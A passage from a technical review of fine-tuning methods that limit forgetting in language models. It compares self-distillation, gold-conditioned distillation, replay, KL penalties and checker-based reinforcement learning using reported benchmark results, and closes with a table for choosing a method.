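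All this relies on the model understanding the reference answer when it sees one. On ToolAlpaca, a data set for calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent of the examples unaided and all of them with the reference answer in its prompt. The informed model was also closer to the starting model than a model fine-tuned on the reference answers was, at 0.68 nats against 1.26. (These are probably not divergences for whole answers. By the earlier formula, going from 42 to 100 percent correct takes at least 0.87 nats, if sampled answers succeed at those rates.)

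### Skills learned singly and in sequence

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks. Each cell below gives accuracy on the task and then the average of six general tests, in percent. The repair in the third row is a method from Thinking Machines. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answers general prompts and learns to match the starting model's probabilities on those answers.

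| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Reference answers | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Reference answers, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| On-policy SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

On-policy SDFT learned more than ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most one point of general ability. The comparison probably exaggerates its advantage in preserving general ability, because the researchers chose the settings for every method by validation score on the trained task. Joshi and colleagues found that settings chosen this way can cause much more forgetting than slightly gentler ones.

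In a separate test on tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues had the informed teacher write answers in advance, then trained the student either on that stored text or on the teacher's probabilities for it. Both versions beat training on the reference answers but did worse than on-policy SDFT. The benefit of SDFT therefore comes partly from the informed teacher and partly from using text the student generates during training.

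When the researchers trained one model on the three tasks in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next under on-policy SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a shorter sequence on Qwen3-1.7B, with 300 steps on tool use and then 300 on science. Under on-policy SDFT, the tool-use score fell 2.1 points after the switch and finished at 49.4 percent, still above the 43.3 percent measured before training.

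The method can also train a reasoning model using answers that contain no reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2 percent on the medical questions before training, 23.5 percent after training on the reference answers, and 43.7 percent after on-policy SDFT. Its answers shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 after training on the reference answers, but only to 4,180 after on-policy SDFT.

That result seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments described earlier, in which teachers that could see a solution suppressed useful doubt. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, also found that such teachers made reasoning models worse. Robert and Qader, borrowing a criterion from robotics, suggest that extra information is safe for the teacher to use if the student could work it out from what it will have at test time, and harmful if the student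 would have to assume or memorise it. A medical answer that follows from the symptoms would meet this criterion more easily than the key trick in a competition problem.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured both a benefit and a drawback of showing the teacher the reference answer. The researchers took partial answers from failed attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model recovered a correct answer from 37 percent of them without the reference answer and from 77 percent with it. An unrelated reference answer gave 32 percent, so the improvement came from the reference's content rather than the longer prompt. But a student that doesn't see the reference can't fully match probabilities that depend on it. If identical partial answers should continue with "7" under one reference and "9" under another, the student can at best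 split its probability between them. Training can therefore make the student less certain at the points where the reference gives the teacher the most information.

On-policy SDFT also has practical drawbacks. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student sometimes picked up openings such as "Based on the text...", which Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. They also struggled to turn a model that doesn't write out its reasoning into one that does.

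### Keeping the reference text but softening the target

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the informed teacher but drop the sampling. In their method, gold-conditioned distillation, the student reads the reference answer up to each position, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning then uses a one-hot target, which gives the next reference token a probability of one and every other token zero. Gold-conditioned distillation uses the teacher's probabilities instead:

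$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}, y_{\text{ref},<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\text{ref},<t})\big).$$

The teacher's prompt contains the whole reference answer and an instruction to repeat it, so at most positions the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability. It spreads the probability more where another word would fit as well, such as "mass" for "weight" or "get" for "create". At these positions, the student, Qwen2.5-3B, gave the reference token an average probability of 0.10 before training, and the teacher gave it 0.55. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the student's probability to 0.94, and gold-conditioned distillation raised it to 0.86. Training on the teacher's softer targets works a little like masking improbable tokens, except that the model still learns something from them.

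This method doesn't require generating text, so the extra computation is mainly one pass of the teacher over each reference answer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.0 percent on tool use with a frozen teacher, compared with 66.3 percent with a teacher whose weights changed during training and 60.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could therefore compute the teacher's probabilities once and lose little performance on a task like this.

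### Tool use across nine comparisons

Zhu and colleagues, Khamis and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues all used the ToolAlpaca data, so their results fit in one table. It gives tool-use accuracy in percent:

| Model | Study | Before | Reference answers | On-policy SDFT | Gold-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Khamis and colleagues | 43.3 | 62.8 | 52.5 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Khamis and colleagues | 38.1 | 58.7 | 55.6 | not tested |
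| Qwen2.5 3B | Zhu and colleagues | 34.0 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | Zhu and colleagues | 36.1 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Shenfeld and colleagues | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Khamis and colleagues | 42.9 | 64.9 | 70.1 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Khamis and colleagues | 11.3 | 47.4 | 50.5 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhu and colleagues | 52.6 | 66.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
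| Qwen3 8B Base | Zhu and colleagues | 55.7 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

On-policy SDFT did worse than training on the reference answers for all four of the smallest models and better for every larger one except Llama. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trend within one model family on the chemistry task. With on-policy SDFT, the 3B version of Qwen2.5 learned less than it did from reference answers, while the 7B version scored four points higher and the 14B version seven points higher. They attribute the trend to larger models making better use of an example in the prompt. The test has only 97 questions, so gaps of one to three points mean little.

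Llama's result looks like a failed training run. On-policy SDFT lowered its tool-use score by 17.5 points from before training, and the same setup cut its score on biology questions from 70.8 to 43.9 percent. Five random seeds gave almost the same tool-use score, which rules out chance, but poorly chosen training settings could still be the cause. Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates for on-policy SDFT but report that search only for a different task.

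Llama's average on five general tests was 66.0 percent before training. It was 64.0 after training on reference answers, 66.0 after on-policy SDFT and 64.8 after gold-conditioned distillation. On-policy SDFT's unchanged average is not a benefit here, because the model didn't learn the task. Gold-conditioned distillation scored one point higher on the task than training on reference answers, and 0.8 points higher on the general tests. Its advantage on the general tests was also below one point with the other three models.

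The improvement on the task is more convincing for the two small Qwen models, where it was 5.6 and 6.4 points over five seeds. But on chemistry, physics and biology questions, gold-conditioned distillation did better than training on the reference answers in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six.

### Recent news

Facts that the model has never seen separate the methods more sharply. Zhu and colleagues trained three models on 400 questions about news from after the models' training data ended, reworded so that the test questions would look different. Each cell gives accuracy on the news and then the general average:

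| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B Base | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 62.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| Reference answers | 36.8 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| On-policy SDFT | 10.3 / 59.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | 38.0 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

On-policy SDFT barely taught the facts, and changing its learning rate hardly helped. A likely reason is that the student has to generate the start of a correct answer before it can learn the rest. If the invented company name "Orsel" consists of the tokens "Or" and "sel", the teacher can raise the probability of "Or" at the right place, but the student isn't trained to produce "sel" there until it has generated "Or". Training on the reference text teaches both tokens at once.

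Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about natural disasters in 2025, drawn from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The model got 89 percent of the answers fully right when trained with on-policy SDFT, and 80 percent when trained on the reference answers. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98 and 80 percent.

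But their teacher had both the article and the answer in its prompt. Accuracy fell to 75 percent with the article alone, and lower still with the answer alone. So on-policy SDFT was worse than ordinary fine-tuning in this study too when the teacher was given only the reference answer, though by less than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. This study's data also had many questions about each article, which gives the student several chances to learn the same fact.

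Softening the targets did not prevent the forgetting that comes with learning new facts. After training on news, TruthfulQA scores fell by 14 to 22 points, about equally with reference answers and gold-conditioned distillation.

### Replaying general text

All the methods so far change how the model learns the task. Replay keeps the task training the same and adds general text to help the model retain its other abilities. The original training data is rarely available, but a language model can write a substitute.

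Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, sample text $z$ from a frozen copy of the starting model and add a second term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

The second term equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$ plus a constant. By the earlier derivation, unfiltered samples have no average effect on the model that wrote them. Once training on the task has changed the model, they pull it back toward the original. A developer can instead train the model to match the frozen model's full probabilities at each position, rather than train on the sampled tokens. This gives the same gradient on average, with less noise.

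In the one experiment at a practical scale, the researchers taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get general text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced text such as the abstract of a clinical trial, a piece about Cinderella and some Python code. Training the model to match the frozen model's probabilities on this text nearly eliminated the drop in scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests. Matching probabilities on text from another model's training data worked just as well. Training on that text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, presumably because the model was learning a second unfamiliar distribution.

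Replay also let the researchers use high learning rates, which shortens training. But replay doesn't help much when a model has no spare capacity. A tiny model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. With replay, the same kind of model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit may matter in practice, though most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters.

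*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adding Welsh, British cultural knowledge and better use of a computer terminal to Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model with 120 billion parameters. About 22 percent of the training examples were replay. They included 8,200 conversations that the starting model wrote in response to general prompts, and 15,000 examples from its original training data. Accuracy rose from 56.0 to 61.3 percent on a Welsh version of MMLU, and from 93.6 to 94.0 percent on GSM8K. These results show that replay is workable in a model of this size, but not how much it contributes.

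The report has no 120B run without replay, and training was gentle. In trials on a 4B model, fine-tuning without the model-written conversations lowered IFEval from 88.7 to 86.1 percent and GSM8K from 85.8 to 81.7. Adding them brought IFEval back to 88.2 but left GSM8K at 81.1. Drayson also changed other settings between these runs, so the results are only weak evidence that replay protects the abilities it covers and not others.

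Replay can also repair a model after fine-tuning. In Shenfeld and colleagues' first table, this step recovered 45 to 81 percent of the lost general ability and changed task accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. It is therefore useful for a model that someone has already fine-tuned badly.

### Penalties on divergence

A KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to the starting model's on some chosen text, and the choice of text matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues applied the penalty to the reference answers while teaching Qwen2.5-3B facts from the news. A weight of 0.1 changed little, and weights of 0.3 or more left accuracy well below that of ordinary fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, since the penalty and the task loss pushed the probabilities of the same tokens in opposite directions. They did not report whether the penalty reduced forgetting.

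Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAug*, put the penalty on the prompt, where there is nothing to learn. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on CRAG, a set of questions accompanied by retrieved documents, and compared their method with rewriting SDFT and with replay of conversations that the model had made up. CRAG scores run from −100 to 100, and the other columns are in percent:

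| Training | CRAG | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −13.1 | 71.9 | 69.6 |
| Reference answers | 8.8 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting SDFT | 4.3 | 54.7 | 69.3 |
| Model-written replay | 6.2 | 58.0 | 68.4 |
| Penalty on the prompt | 10.9 | 62.1 | 69.5 |

The prompt penalty needs only the starting model's probabilities, with no additional data or checking. It was the only remedy here that did not reduce the task gain. However, retrieved documents make prompts long, which gives the penalty plenty of varied text to work on, while a one-line arithmetic question would provide far less.

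A third option is to apply the penalty to answers that the current model samples, as *RAFT* does in its second stage. Khamis and colleagues added such a penalty, with a weight of only 0.002, to their variant of on-policy SDFT. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved 26 of 32 general scores and worsened five, but did not improve performance on the trained tasks. On-policy SDFT plausibly needs such an anchor, because its teacher changes with the student and nothing else in the loss refers to the starting model.

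### Reinforcement learning with a checker

If a program can check the answers, the developer can skip targets altogether. With a reward $r$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Chen and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, and leaves the proportions among right answers unchanged. For any question the model can sometimes solve, the result is almost exactly the filtered distribution $q$, so reinforcement learning has the same target as training on the model's own accepted answers. But reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers as the model changes, which is why the model forgot so little in Chen and colleagues' experiments and those in *RL's Razor*.

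A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers fail. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it used nearly six times as much GPU time as fine-tuning on fixed targets.

On-policy SDFT gives feedback on every token and needs only one sample per prompt, whereas GRPO gives one score per answer. The more detailed feedback may increase forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that SDPO, another on-policy self-distillation method, forgot much more than GRPO. Fresh samples are evidently not enough to prevent forgetting if matching the teacher's probabilities changes the model a lot.

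### Choosing a method

Training on the reference answers at two or three lower learning rates takes the fewest resources, so it is the first experiment to run in every case. It should measure some general abilities as well as the task. If the model still forgets too much, the choice of method depends mainly on whether answers can be checked reliably and on what the model can already do.

| Situation | Try first | Main cost or risk |
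|---|---|---|
| A checker exists and the model solves many of the questions at least sometimes | Stored own answers, with rewordings and reference answers for the rest | One round of sampling; text goes stale in long training |
| The same, with several times the computing budget | New own answers each epoch, or reinforcement learning | Repeated sampling; nothing learned from questions that always fail |
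| A checker exists but the model rarely succeeds | Checked rewordings, or on-policy SDFT with a larger model | Rewordings may stay improbable |
| No reliable checker, about 7 billion parameters or more | On-policy SDFT | About four times the training time |
| No reliable checker, and a small model or little computing time | Gold-conditioned distillation or token masking | Small or uncertain gains in retention |
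| The content is new to the model | Put the facts in the prompt; otherwise reference answers or gold-conditioned distillation, with replay | Forgetting remains likely |
| The prompts are long and varied | A KL penalty on the prompt | One pass of the starting model over each prompt |
| An already tuned model has lost general ability | Repair on general prompts | Partial recovery |

Before running on-policy SDFT, a developer can test the teacher by showing the model the reference answers to a sample of questions and having it write its own. Unless most of its answers are good, its probabilities are unlikely to be a useful guide. For a reasoning model, the developer should also check that these answers aren't much shorter than those it writes without seeing the reference.

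New facts need separate treatment, because a task may combine them with skills the model already has. A support assistant might already write polite replies but be unable to state the company's return policy. The developer could use the model's own answers for questions that need only existing skills and reference answers for questions about the policy. Alternatively, the developer could give the teacher in on-policy SDFT the policy document as well as the reference answer.

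Replay can be combined with almost any of these methods. It is most attractive when the task set is large or the learning rate has to be high, and least attractive when the model is small and heavily trained. The replayed text should cover the abilities that matter. Documents that the model writes from an empty prompt may preserve knowledge, but an assistant also needs replayed conversations, including refusals if it has to keep its safety training. Marek and colleagues' default was one replayed sequence for every four from the task, which adds about a quarter to the training text. When replay is used, the general tests should include at least one ability that the replayed text doesn't cover.
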